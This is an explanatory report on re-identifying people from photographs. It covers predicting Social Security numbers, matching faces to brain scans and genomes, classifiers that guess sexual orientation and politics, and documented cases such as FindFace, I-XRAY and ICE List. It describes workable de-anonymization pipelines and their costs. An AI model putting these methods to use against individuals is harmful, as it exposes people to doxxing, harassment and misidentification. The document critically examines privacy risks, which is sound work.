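They also built a demonstration iPhone app that ran the whole process in real time. It photographed a face, found the most similar Facebook photo, looked up the name on people-search sites and displayed the name and a predicted number over the person's face. If several people had the same name, the app chose one who lived in the state where the phone was. The paper gives no success rate for the app, which could go wrong at any of these steps.

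### How the 2011 change affects the result

On June 25, 2011, about six weeks before the team presented its work, the government began issuing Social Security numbers at random. The first digits of a new number no longer depend on the state, so a birth date and home town do not help predict them.

The change applies only to people getting their first number. Existing holders kept theirs, according to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* In December 2026, the method would therefore fail for nearly all American children under 15 and for immigrants who received their first number after the change. Daniel is 41, so if he grew up in the United States, his number follows the old pattern.

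The earlier steps do not depend on how the government issues numbers. A matched profile can still reveal a date of birth or a home town, and other organizations may ask for those details in security questions.

### Matching photographs to brain scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the person's face from it. Researchers share such scans without names, but often with diagnoses, cognitive test scores or genetic data. Anyone who matched a scan to a named photo could learn that person's data.

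Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested this with 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had taken part in studies at the Mayo Clinic. They photographed each volunteer from five slightly different angles. They also built a three-dimensional face from each volunteer's MRI scan, made within the previous three months, and produced 10 pictures of it with varied lighting and viewpoints.

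Microsoft Azure, a commercial face recognition service, compared each photograph with the 84 rebuilt faces and returned a ranked list of the 50 most similar. The researchers then added up the scores from each person's five photos.

The correct scan was the top match for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83%) and among the top five for 80 (95%). A random guess would be right about 1% of the time. These results came even though the rebuilt faces had no hair or skin color, and lying in a scanner had slightly changed their shape. In a 2012 study, older software matched only 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans.

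Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2021), in *Changing the face of neuroimaging research*, tested 157 volunteers, including the original 84, with a newer version of Azure. It matched 153 of them (97%), a higher rate than in the earlier test, although the gallery was almost twice as large.

Microsoft has since restricted access to its face recognition services, but free software can also make these matches. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) matched 58% to 59% of 182 participants with the best free programs they tried (*Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*). That is well below Azure's 98%, but a person without special access could still identify most participants under the same conditions.

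The match rate also depends on the type of scan. In *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing* (2023), software matched 96% to 98% of the detailed three-dimensional scans that researchers use to study brain structure. Scans of brain activity, blood flow or the movement of water through tissue show the face poorly, and the software matched between 0% and 8% of them.

The software had good conditions in all these tests, because the participants posed for their photos and each person's scan was in the gallery. Harborfox's beach photo might work less well, and nothing on his profile suggests he ever took part in a brain study.

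### Removing the face from a scan

Researchers can remove the face from a scan before they share it, which they call defacing. Defacing programs find the face in the image and blank it out. One program, mri_reface, instead replaces the face with an average of many people's faces.

In 2021, Schwarz and colleagues measured how well four such programs prevented matching. They tried to match the altered scans as they were, then again after filling in the missing parts with an average face, as a skilled attacker might.

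| Program | Matched using the altered scan | Matched after filling in missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| mri_deface | 10% | 33% |
| pydeface | 10% | 38% |
| fsl_deface | 3% | 28% |
| mri_reface | 30% | Not tested |

Blanking out the face often stopped the software from detecting one, which explains the low rates in the middle column. But mri_deface and pydeface often left the eyes in place. Once the researchers had filled in the rest, the software had a complete face to analyze, and the original features that remained were sometimes enough for a match. Only 8 of the 157 people were identifiable whichever of the four programs was used, so most people's protection depended on the choice of program.

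Later de-facing software prevented more matches. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues, 2025), Azure matched 98.1% of 207 participants with unaltered scans, 11.6% after a newer program called MiDeFace, and 8.2% after mri_reface. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large American project that shares brain scans, chose mri_reface for its current phase after comparing several methods.

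Image generators could undo some of the protection that comes from removing faces from head scans. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (2025) describes using a generator to rebuild faces from defaced scans. The rebuilt faces were closer in shape to the originals than an average face was. That measurement compares surfaces, so it does not show what share of people face recognition software would match.

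Replacing the face may offer better protection against such attacks. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the original faces from 469 scans altered by that program. Even their most advanced attempt produced faces no closer to the originals than a population average was.

### How brain scan matching changes with gallery size

The Mayo Clinic galleries held between 84 and 207 people. No collection of both photos and brain scans is large enough to test a whole city, so Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack used a simulation in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (2024).

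The researchers gave each imaginary person 1,000 random features and made a noisier copy to stand for another image of the same person. A program looked for the original most similar to each copy. The researchers adjusted the noise until the program's success rate among 157 people was close to the rate for defaced scans in the 2021 study, and then they added more people.

The largest group represents everyone aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. An attacker could narrow the search to one of the smaller groups using details that often accompany a scan. For example, about 6,500 people in the area are Black women aged 25 to 29.

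| People who might match | Face removed | Face removed, then filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

With 5,500 times as many people, the success rate for scans with filled-in faces fell by a factor of about 60. It was still far above chance, but an attacker who named the top candidate would almost always be wrong. The simulation treated faces as sets of independent random features, which real faces are not, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It also did not cover unaltered scans, for which the success rate would start at 97% and probably fall more slowly.

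How far these figures apply depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who has an unnamed scan and wants to find out whose it is must search photos of everyone who might have taken part, so the lower rows of the table apply. But a colleague who knows that Daniel took part in a study of 157 people can compare his photo with just those 157 scans, regardless of the size of Pittsburgh. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes this second attack as the easier one, and the Mayo Clinic experiments tested it.

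If the colleague doesn't know whether Daniel took part in the study, Daniel's scan is probably not in the gallery. A random person from a pool of 865,000 has about a 0.02% chance of being among the study's 157 participants, so software that always returned the most similar scan would be wrong nearly every time.

As in the hospital example, knowing that Daniel took part would reveal his diagnosis if everyone in the study had the same disease.

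*Exploring de-anonymization risks in PET imaging* (2024) matched faces rebuilt from PET scans, which show activity in the body's tissues, to faces rebuilt from CT scans of the same 853 patients. For 72% of patients, the correct CT face was among the 10 most similar to the PET face. The rate fell only to 71% after the researchers added 10,168 other face pictures to the gallery, but those pictures may have been easy to reject if they looked unlike faces rebuilt from CT scans. The study did not use photographs of the patients, so its results are weak evidence of how well a search that starts with a profile photo would work.

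Specialists still regard unaltered structural scans as identifiable. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of many types of brain data on a scale from 1 to 5. Twenty of the 22 lists included these scans, and their median rating was 5, with very little disagreement. But Pernet and colleagues caution against treating the match rates in tests as the risk to a real participant, because every scan in the tests had a known photo to match.

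### Matching photographs to genomes

A genome contains clues to a person's appearance. Earlier studies had matched genomes to detailed three-dimensional face images made in laboratories. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* (Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik, 2021) tested whether ordinary photos from the web would also work.

Researchers found photos of 126 users of OpenSNP, a website where people publicly shared their genetic data. Some users had posted a photo there. The researchers found the other photos by searching for the same usernames on different sites, then checked that each photo fitted the user's description of their own appearance. Many of these users could therefore be found more directly through their username than through their DNA.

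Four neural networks estimated sex, hair color, eye color and skin color from each photo. The program then compared the estimates with every genome and calculated

score = Σ log *P*(trait | genome)

Here *P*(trait | genome) is the probability that someone with those genetic variants has the trait in the photo. For a photo of a woman with blue eyes, a genome scores high if it is female and has variants common among people with blue eyes. The genome with the highest total is the rank-1 match.

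The correct genome came first in up to 25% of searches when the gallery held about 10 genomes, compared with 10% by chance. With more than 100 genomes, this rate was negligible. The researchers got the 25% figure by assuming that the software identifies all four traits perfectly. The share of searches with the correct genome in the top five approached 80% in the smallest galleries, compared with 50% by chance in a gallery of 10, and was just under 20% with more than 100 genomes.

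The method fails in large galleries mainly because four traits cannot distinguish many people. The program used two categories for sex and three for each of the other traits, which gives only 54 combinations (2 × 3 × 3 × 3). In a gallery of 10,000 genomes, about 185 people would share each combination on average. A face embedding can distinguish people of the same sex and coloring, but the program could not compare such fine details with DNA.

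The study also reports an area under the curve (AUC) above 70% for the full set of 126 genomes. The AUC is the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one, so random guessing would give 50%. At 70%, an average of about 38 of the 125 wrong genomes would still score higher than the right one, so a program with that AUC could fail to identify almost everyone.

The researchers conclude that the risk to most people is low, although it rises if an attacker can narrow the gallery to a few candidates. Every gallery in their tests included the matching genome, which a real attacker could not count on.

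### Guessing sexual orientation from a face

The best-known attempt to estimate a trait from a photo alone is *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* by Wang and Kosinski (2018). They collected 35,326 photos of 14,776 white adults from an American dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners that person was looking for.

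Researchers computed an embedding for each face with a network trained to recognize people, then trained a simple classifier to predict sexual orientation from the embedding. With one photo per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five photos per person, it was 91% for men and 83% for women. People who judged the same kind of photos were right for 61% of pairs of men and 54% of pairs of women.

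The 81% figure means that when the software is given photos of one gay man and one heterosexual man, it gives the gay man the higher score 81% of the time. In ordinary use, photos don't come in such pairs. Many readers mistook the figure for the share of men the software classified correctly.

The share of positive guesses that are correct depends on how common the trait is. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 men are gay, the rate Wang and Kosinski used in their example. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a classifier with an AUC of 81% can use a threshold that flags about 73% of gay men and about 27% of heterosexual men. It would flag 51 gay men and 251 heterosexual men, so only 17% of the flagged men would be gay.

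Wang and Kosinski addressed this problem by looking only at the highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 men with five photos each, 70 of whom were gay, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men were gay, as were 9 of the top 10. This partly answers the objection, because someone looking for a few likely targets could be right quite often. But a list of the top 10 would miss 61 of the 70 gay men and provide no useful information about most individuals.

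### What the classifiers may be detecting

Wang and Kosinski suggested that some of the signal came from the shape of the face, which they linked to a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Critics replied that people on dating sites choose how to present themselves, so the software may have relied on differences in grooming and photography.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. A rule that used only eyeshadow could tell which of two women was a lesbian and which was heterosexual 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70%, almost the same as the software's 71% for women with one photo.

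They also argued that camera angle could explain apparent differences in face shape. A photo taken from below makes the jaw look larger, while one taken from above makes the eyes and forehead more prominent. If groups tend to hold their cameras at different angles, software could register that as a difference in anatomy.

Wang and Kosinski had anticipated some of these objections. They used a network designed to recognize the same person despite changes in expression, lighting and pose, so its embeddings should contain less information about those features. A classifier that used only the outline of the face still had an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women. They also argued that the threat to privacy is the same whether a classifier relies on the shape of a jaw or on a haircut.

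The first part of that reply is only partly convincing, because an embedding can retain traces of pose or makeup even if its designers tried to remove them, and the outline of a face in a photo changes with camera angle, weight and beard. The argument about privacy is stronger, though a man can change his haircut or choose another photo more easily than he can change the shape of his jaw.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) tested similar classifiers on 20,910 other photos from dating sites. Accuracy was 68% for men and 77% for women, so this time women were easier to classify. When Leuner blurred the faces so heavily that little remained except color and brightness, accuracy was still 63% for men and 72% for women. This supports the critics, because a blurred photo shows very little of a face's shape. But deliberate changes to makeup, glasses, facial hair and head pose did not alter the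 predictions much, so no single one of these explains the results.

Both studies used dating photos, in which people may want to signal their orientation. Neither shows how a classifier would perform on Daniel's office portrait. Harborfox's orientation is already clear from the site he uses, so the stranger would learn nothing new by guessing it from the beach photo.

### Guessing political orientation

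*Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images* (Kosinski, 2021) used photos of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given photos of one liberal and one conservative, facial recognition software identified which was which 72% of the time. Accuracy was 55% for human judges and 66% for predictions from a 100-question personality test.

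Some of that accuracy came from demographics, since age, sex and ethnicity are related to political views, but accuracy fell only to 69% when both people in a pair matched on all three. Head position alone predicted political views with 58% accuracy, and facial expression alone with 57%. Head position and expression therefore explain part of the result, but the software was also using something that Kosinski had not measured.

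Political groups are usually closer in size than groups defined by sexual orientation, so the base rate is less of a problem. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and the same bell-curve assumption as before, a pair accuracy of 72% means that about 66% of guesses about individuals would be correct.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang responded to the objection about self-presentation with a laboratory study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images of Expressionless Faces* (2024). It used standardized photos of 591 people, who faced the camera with a neutral expression, wore black T-shirts, tied back their hair and removed makeup and jewelry.

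After the researchers controlled for age, sex and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated at 0.22 with political orientation. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political orientation. If the software guessed which of two random people was more conservative, it would be right about 57% of the time, assuming that both the predictions and political orientation follow bell curves.

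This result is not directly comparable with the 72% from 2021, because pairs of random people often have similar views. The study does support the claim that some signal remains when the photographer controls pose and grooming, but that signal is very weak for judging any particular person.

### Attributes that vision-language models infer from photos

The earlier classifiers learned one trait at a time from cropped faces. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can use the whole photo and answer questions about many attributes without special training. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero, Staab and Vechev, 2024) tested this on pictures posted on Reddit.

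The researchers looked for images that revealed something about the person who posted them without showing that person directly. People labeled each poster's attributes, such as location, age, sex, occupation and income, and the models tried to infer the same attributes. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the labels 77.6% of the time. Newer models are much more capable, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

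The 77.6% figure is the share of answers that were correct, unlike the AUC for sexual orientation. It combines easy and difficult attributes. The test used only pictures in which a person had found something to label, so a random holiday photo may reveal much less. The labels were also people's judgments, so an answer scored as correct could be wrong.

The result supports the critics' point about backgrounds, since a room or street can reveal a great deal without a face. It also shows that hiding a face has limits. If Daniel covered his face in the beach photo, software might not recognize him, but a pier or shop sign behind him could still reveal the place.

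### How a wrong match differs from a wrong guess

The facts attached to a correct match are as reliable as the record they came from. A wrong match, such as one with Peter Hale, gives the stranger a whole set of false details, which may look convincing because they fit together.

Inferring an attribute from a face changes the probability that the person has it. In the calculation above, a positive result from the sexual orientation classifier raised that probability from 7% to 17%, while a lone match in the stranger's city search had an 80% chance of being correct. Both figures rest on invented or simplified inputs, but they show why a positive result from an "81% accurate" classifier can be much less reliable than a good face match.

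A wrong match is also easier to discover than a wrong guess about Daniel's politics. The stranger can check a match by looking for another photo of Daniel or finding out whether he lives in the right city. To check a guess about his politics, the stranger would need to find something Daniel had said or done, which usually requires knowing who he is. A second classifier may repeat the first one's mistake if it relies on the same clothes or camera angle.

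Some methods are subject to both kinds of error. The Social Security prediction required a correct match and then a correct estimate from the birth date and home town. If a match had an 80% chance of being right and the estimate succeeded within four attempts 28% of the time, the stranger would have about a 22% chance of getting Daniel's first five digits. A wrong match could still produce five plausible digits, and the stranger couldn't tell from them that they were based on another man's birthday.

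## Reported identifications of strangers from photographs

Unlike researchers who test face matching, people who use it to identify strangers seldom record how many people they search for, and the public learns of their searches only if they publish the results or a journalist writes about them. Four projects received enough coverage to reconstruct roughly what happened. A photographer searched for metro passengers, two students for people they met around Harvard, activists for masked immigration officers, and an investigative outlet for people in the Epstein files.

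### Metro passengers in St. Petersburg

FindFace was a Russian website and app that launched on February 18, 2016. Users uploaded a photo of someone's face, and the service searched VKontakte for that person's profile. Its founder, Maxim Perlin, promoted it as a way to photograph an attractive stranger in a club and then write to her. N-Tech.Lab, a Moscow start-up with fewer than ten employees, supplied the recognition software.

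The gallery consisted of photos that VKontakte users had made public. Unlike Facebook and Instagram, VKontakte let outside developers extract them. Turovsky (2016) reports in *The end of privacy* that the gallery held 3 million photos. That seems too low, because Perlin also said the service could identify about 70% of VKontakte's users.

Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old photography student, spent two months photographing about 100 people who sat opposite him on the metro, without asking their permission. He searched for them with FindFace and published metro photos next to the matching profile photos under the title "Your Face Is Big Data".

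Tsvetkov's reported 70% success rate in finding the passengers he photographed applies only to young people. In *The Russian Art of Meta-Stalking*, published by the news site Global Voices, he gives 70% for young people and half that for older ones. Computerworld's *Your face is big data* (2016), for which he answered questions by email, gives 60 to 70% for people aged about 18 to 35 and adds that older people were harder to find. Splinter's *This face recognition company is causing havoc in Russia* and Privacy International's *Russian art project both highlights and illustrates big data issues* both cite Global Voices but leave out the age limit, giving 70% for everyone he photographed.

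The overall rate must have been lower, but the reports don't give the number of passengers in each age group. If half of the 100 were young, rates of 70% for them and 35% for the rest would mean he found about 53 people. Identity Week's *Russian photographer explores implications of face recognition* reports that he found the profiles of at least 24. The rate for young people is also imprecise. With 50 young passengers, the 95% confidence interval around 70% would run from about 56% to 81%.

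Tsvetkov seems to have checked the matches by comparing the photos himself. None of the reports mentions a passenger confirming a match, so some may have been look-alikes. Journalists at Global Voices ran one search whose answer they could check, using a photo of Tsvetkov from an interview. FindFace found his VKontakte account, where he had posted about a dozen selfies.

If Tsvetkov's matches were correct, at least 70% of the young passengers had a usable public photo on VKontakte, compared with the 30% assumed in the search for harborfox. Much of FindFace's apparent success may therefore have come from VKontakte's popularity and the fact that most of its users left their photos public.

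### Women who had appeared in pornography

On April 9, 2016, three days after news outlets covered Tsvetkov's project, users of the anonymous Russian forum Dvach began to identify women who had appeared in pornography and to search for women who advertised on a prostitution website. According to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016), the users saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages and sent messages about the women to their families and friends. Turovsky reports that they also posted pictures of the women with their children and parents.

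The relatives already knew each woman's name, and they learned about the films because of the match. Daniel's colleagues could learn about his dating profile in the same way. The forum users decided for themselves which matches were right, and nobody appears to have counted the women they exposed or misidentified. If FindFace returned a look-alike, the look-alike's family would have received the same messages about a film she wasn't in.

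This use was foreseeable, because Perlin's team had tested the service before the launch on screenshots from pornographic films and photos from prostitution websites. After the campaign began, Perlin said that he could not prevent people from using FindFace this way but would help find those responsible. VKontakte blocked a group that the forum users had set up there.

Turovsky also describes a man who used FindFace to warn women about videos secretly filmed in public restrooms. He began after a stranger used the service to contact one of his relatives about such a video. He spent about 30 hours going through the images and wrote to women whose profiles matched, asking one, "Excuse me, is this you in the photo?"

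A few of the women confirmed that they were in the videos, but most never answered. A woman might have ignored the message because FindFace had picked the wrong person or because she did not want to discuss the video with a stranger, so even though the man asked for confirmation, his results cannot show how often the software was wrong.

FindFace closed its public search in September 2018 to concentrate on governments and businesses, according to Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019). Other services soon offered similar searches. One of them, FindClone, cost $5 a month, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*.

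### Camera glasses at Harvard

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, published a video of a system named I-XRAY. It combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a search engine that finds photos of similar faces on public web pages. According to *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), the glasses streamed video to a program that detected faces and submitted them to face search engines. If the results led to a name, the program looked it up in public databases for details such as a phone number or home address, and sent what it found to the wearer's phone.

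The students tried the system on classmates and strangers around campus and in Cambridge. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* reports that two of the people in the video did not know about the experiment. *Dox Glasses* (Tatter, Vaitkus and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the students approached a man as he boarded a train, and that the man learned how the student had recognized him only when he saw the video a month later.

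In another scene, Ardayfio greets a woman at a station by name and says he thinks they met through a local foundation. She replies, "Oh, yeah", which suggests that I-XRAY had found the right name and a real connection to the foundation. But the two had never met, so she was also agreeing to something false. A friendly reply is poor evidence that every detail is correct, because people may go along with a confident stranger out of politeness. That politeness would also help a con artist who knew a few true facts about someone.

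ID Tech Wire's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns* quotes Ardayfio as saying that the students identified "dozens of people". The students did not say how many attempts they made. If they identified 36 people, their success rate would be 90% with 40 attempts and 9% with 400. Even the footage they chose to publish includes mistakes, according to PC Gamer's *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone*.

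They also did not measure how often the system returned an outdated address or the details of another person with the same name, and they did not compare the campus with other places. Students may be easier than most people to find in a web search because universities, clubs and student newspapers often publish photos with names.

In *I-XRAY*, a document they published about the project, Nguyen and Ardayfio said they would not release the tool and explained how people could remove themselves from the services it used. Ardayfio argued that far more people would learn of the danger than would misuse the idea. Giorgi Gobronidze, who runs PimEyes, replied that the students had given malicious people "a blueprint".

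Some evidence supports Gobronidze's concern. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes new tool will be able to search billions of faces* reports that PimEyes received 53 requests to connect other software to its search engine within a month of the video, compared with seven in the whole previous year. Some of these requests may have come from people with harmless plans, so the increase doesn't measure misuse, but it suggests that the video attracted people who wanted to build similar tools as well as people who wanted protection from them.

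### Masked immigration officers

In June 2025, Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded ICE List, a website that names officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many officers wore masks during raids. Biometric Update's *US immigration crackdown spurs wave of digital resistance* describes how the project tried to identify them from video footage. Software generated the hidden part of an officer's face, and volunteers then searched the public web for the completed picture with PimEyes and similar tools.

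Skinner claims that this works if at least 35% of the face is visible. The reports cite no test of that figure, and the claim does not specify which part of the face must be visible. Eyes and eyebrows may be more useful than the same area of cheek and chin. The software also has to estimate the shape of the hidden mouth and jaw, so the search may find someone who resembles the estimate rather than the person in the photo.

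The Mayo Clinic experiments with brain scans give some support to the general idea, because filling in the missing parts of altered faces led to more matches. However, the experiments used small galleries that always included the right person. On the public web, far more people could resemble a partly invented face, and an officer may have no public photo.

Skinner acknowledges that roughly 60% of the identifications are wrong. It is unclear whether he means the first results or those that remain after volunteers check them. If he means the first results, finding 20 officers would require checking about 50 candidates and rejecting 30. If he means the results that pass the check, a list of 20 names would include about 12 wrong ones.

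In a September 17, 2025 letter to PimEyes about the project, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cited a news report that the activists had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 officers (Blackburn, 2025). But Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing* found no publicly documented and independently verified case of anyone using PimEyes to identify an officer in this way.

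Gobronidze replied that PimEyes does not reveal covered faces or return names, and that its accuracy usually falls when much of a face is hidden. This is consistent with Skinner's account, because the activists used other software to complete the face before uploading it. A search result without a name can still lead to one if it links to a page with a caption that names the person.

PimEyes could not give the number of searches for officers because it does not record the occupations of the people in uploaded photos. It reported 14,424 enforcement actions against users between January 1 and November 1, 2025. About 12 of them (0.08%) followed a report from outside the company. People rarely find out that a stranger has searched for their face, so few can complain.

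Blackburn is concerned that criminal gangs could use the service to target officers and their families. She notes Skinner's own statement that a name is enough to find other personal information. In the letter, she also cites a government figure that assaults on ICE officers had risen by nearly 700%, but she does not link any of those assaults to a face search. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) argues that PimEyes adds to the danger by connecting scattered information, even if every page it finds is already public.

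Skinner calls ICE List an "accountability project". Officers who make arrests in masks and without name tags are hard to hold responsible because the people they arrest and their families cannot identify them. He considers this problem more important than the risk of errors. But naming the wrong person doesn't hold the officer accountable, and it may expose someone unconnected to ICE to threats.

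The size of the list does not show how well the face searches worked, because leaks of staff records produced far more names than the activists are known to have found that way. In August 2025, Biometric Update reported more than 200 entries and thousands of tips a day, some from insiders. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the site had about 2,000 names when a government employee gave Skinner details of roughly 4,500 more people in January 2026. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that another group published 41,191 Homeland Security records in October.

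### Photographs in the Epstein files

In 2026, the nonprofit investigative outlet Decoherence Media published a searchable website of people in the Epstein files, records that the US Department of Justice released about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, the project processed 25,000 images.

Tristan Lee, a cofounder of Decoherence, matched faces mainly with Amazon's face recognition service. To put names to faces, he also searched the public web with PimEyes and FaceCheck, a similar service that seemed to include more photos from social media. He recommends checking any match against other sources.

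Lee chose strict settings because he thought it better to leave someone unnamed than to give the wrong name. The software therefore missed far more people than it misidentified. He flagged the weaker matches for review and found "a few" false positives, but gave no exact number or error rate.

Lee had hoped to avoid looking through all 25,000 images by hand, but the software was too inconsistent. It might detect a person's face in one photo and miss it in another taken seconds apart because the person had turned away. Lee then had to mark the missing face himself. Because the finished collection required extensive human work, the number of people named in it would overstate what the software could do alone.

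Decoherence also chose not to name some people. It removed women if there was any indication that Epstein had abused them, except for three who had also played key roles in his operations. It did not try to identify many other young women whose only clear connection to him was appearing in the photos. These decisions protected possible victims, but they mean that an unnamed person in the collection is not necessarily someone the software failed to recognize.

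Dividing the number of people identified by the number of images would not give a success rate, because one person can appear in hundreds of images and other images show no face. Some of Epstein's associates were public figures with many named photos online, which made them much easier to find than Daniel would be. Many people in the collection remain unidentified. Readers have since supplied some names, which add to the total but don't measure the accuracy of the search.

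### Why these cases give no success rate

People are more likely to publish a successful search than a failed one. Suppose 200 people each try to identify one stranger and 20 succeed. If half of the 20 post about it and nobody reports a failure, readers see 10 successes and no failures. They would see the same thing if only 20 people had tried and all had succeeded, although the success rate would be 100% instead of 10%.

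The choice of photos matters too. Tsvetkov sat across from his subjects, and the man who searched the restroom videos chose a frame in which a woman was looking into the camera. Neither reported results for a random selection of poor images. In the Carnegie Mellon webcam experiment, by contrast, the researchers counted all 93 volunteers, including those they could not find.

Comparing the two faces again is also a weak way to confirm a match, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. Facts the search did not use are better evidence. In 2016, residents of a St. Petersburg building used FindFace to look for two suspected arsonists recorded by an elevator camera. They found two profiles and gave the information to the police. Investigators could then test the match by checking where the two people had been that day.

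### Cost and skill

The reports are more useful as evidence of what a search requires. Tsvetkov told Krishna and Stepanov, in *This Photographer Used An App To Find The Profile Pictures Of People*, that he wrote no code and bought no expensive software. The other two projects in the table needed some programming but used recognition software that anyone could buy access to.

| Project | Reported prices | Reported time |
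|---|---|---|
| Metro passengers, 2016 | 30 free searches, or up to 75 a month for about $2.50 | Two months of taking photos |
| I-XRAY, 2024 | $300 for the glasses and $30 a month for PimEyes | Four days of coding |
| Epstein files, 2026 | About $200 for Amazon's service, $30 a month for PimEyes and $50 for FaceCheck | Two months of work |

Two monthly FindFace subscriptions, about $5 in total at mid-2016 prices, would have covered 100 searches. If Lee paid for PimEyes for two months, the Epstein project cost about $310, or a little over one cent per image. That excludes his labor, which he called "by far the biggest cost".

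Someone who wants to identify only harborfox already has his photo, so they would not need the glasses or a program that processes thousands of images. They could pay for a month of face search and compare the results by eye. Checking whether a promising candidate is really Daniel could take much longer than the search.

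## Face search services now in use

Face search companies gather photos from the web in advance, compute an embedding for each face and keep the embeddings in a permanent index. A customer needs only one photo and a few seconds, whereas the stranger had to collect 100,000 named portraits before searching for harborfox.

### How companies build and search an index

Clearview AI, the New York company that sells face search to police, runs programs that scan social networks, news sites and public registers. Vlačihová explains in *60 miliard tváří* that these programs download every image containing a face. The company stores each face's embedding with a link to the source, a description of the page and sometimes a location, so a match can lead directly to a name.

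A face embedding of 512 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, so 10 billion of them would need about 20 terabytes, or a few hard drives. Searching them quickly is harder than storing them. In Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search*, engineer Terence Liu describes moving the data from expensive memory to disks and using an approximate search. Such methods usually compare the probe with only the most promising part of the index, so they can occasionally miss the best match.

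Clearview AI's index also keeps growing. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reports 20 billion images in spring 2022 and 40 billion in 2023. The company reported 50 billion in June 2024 and now advertises more than 70 billion. A search for Daniel that fails this year may succeed next year, even if he posts nothing new.

### Coverage and access

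PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and a newer service called FaceSearch accept anyone as a customer, while Clearview AI's customers are government agencies. The table relies on the companies' own descriptions, taken from PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* and a company profile in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. The list of Clearview AI's sources comes from an advertisement quoted in 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

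| Service | Advertised index | Sources | Who can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | Over 10 billion images | The open web | Anyone; paid plans start at 75 searches a day |
| FaceCheck.ID | No total given | Social media, news and blogs, videos, mugshots, sex offenders, scammers | Anyone; paying customers see more results |
| FaceSearch | "Millions of sources" | The same six categories | Anyone; a few free searches, then from $5 a week |
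| Clearview AI | Over 70 billion images | News media, mugshot websites, public social media, other open sources | Government agencies |

These are totals of images, not people. If the average person in PimEyes' index appeared in 20 images, 10 billion images would cover 500 million people, or about 6% of the world's population. At five images per person, they would cover 2 billion people. Knowing the true average would still not be enough to calculate the chance of finding Daniel, because celebrities appear in thousands of photos and many other people appear in none.

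For harborfox, which sites a service searches matters more than the total. Daniel's named portrait is on a networking site, so a service that leaves out that site can find him only through another photo. A failed search on one service is therefore weak evidence that no named photo exists.

A face search can also find someone in the background of other people's photos. Michigan Public (2023) reports that PimEyes found such pictures from restaurants and concerts, and that many of the people in them did not know the pictures existed.

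Some services may share an index. FaceCheck.ID sells other developers access to its search, and FaceSearch offers the same six categories, though that could be a coincidence. Some services' owners are also hard to identify. The journalist Craig Silverman sent questions to nine services for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (2025), and only four replied. Some would not say who owned them, and one was based in Iran.

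A face search service restricted to government agencies can still have many users. In 2021, BuzzFeed News found that people at 1,803 American agencies had run almost 340,000 searches with Clearview AI. According to IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021), more than 7,000 people had used it, often without their superiors' knowledge, and some had searched for friends and relatives.

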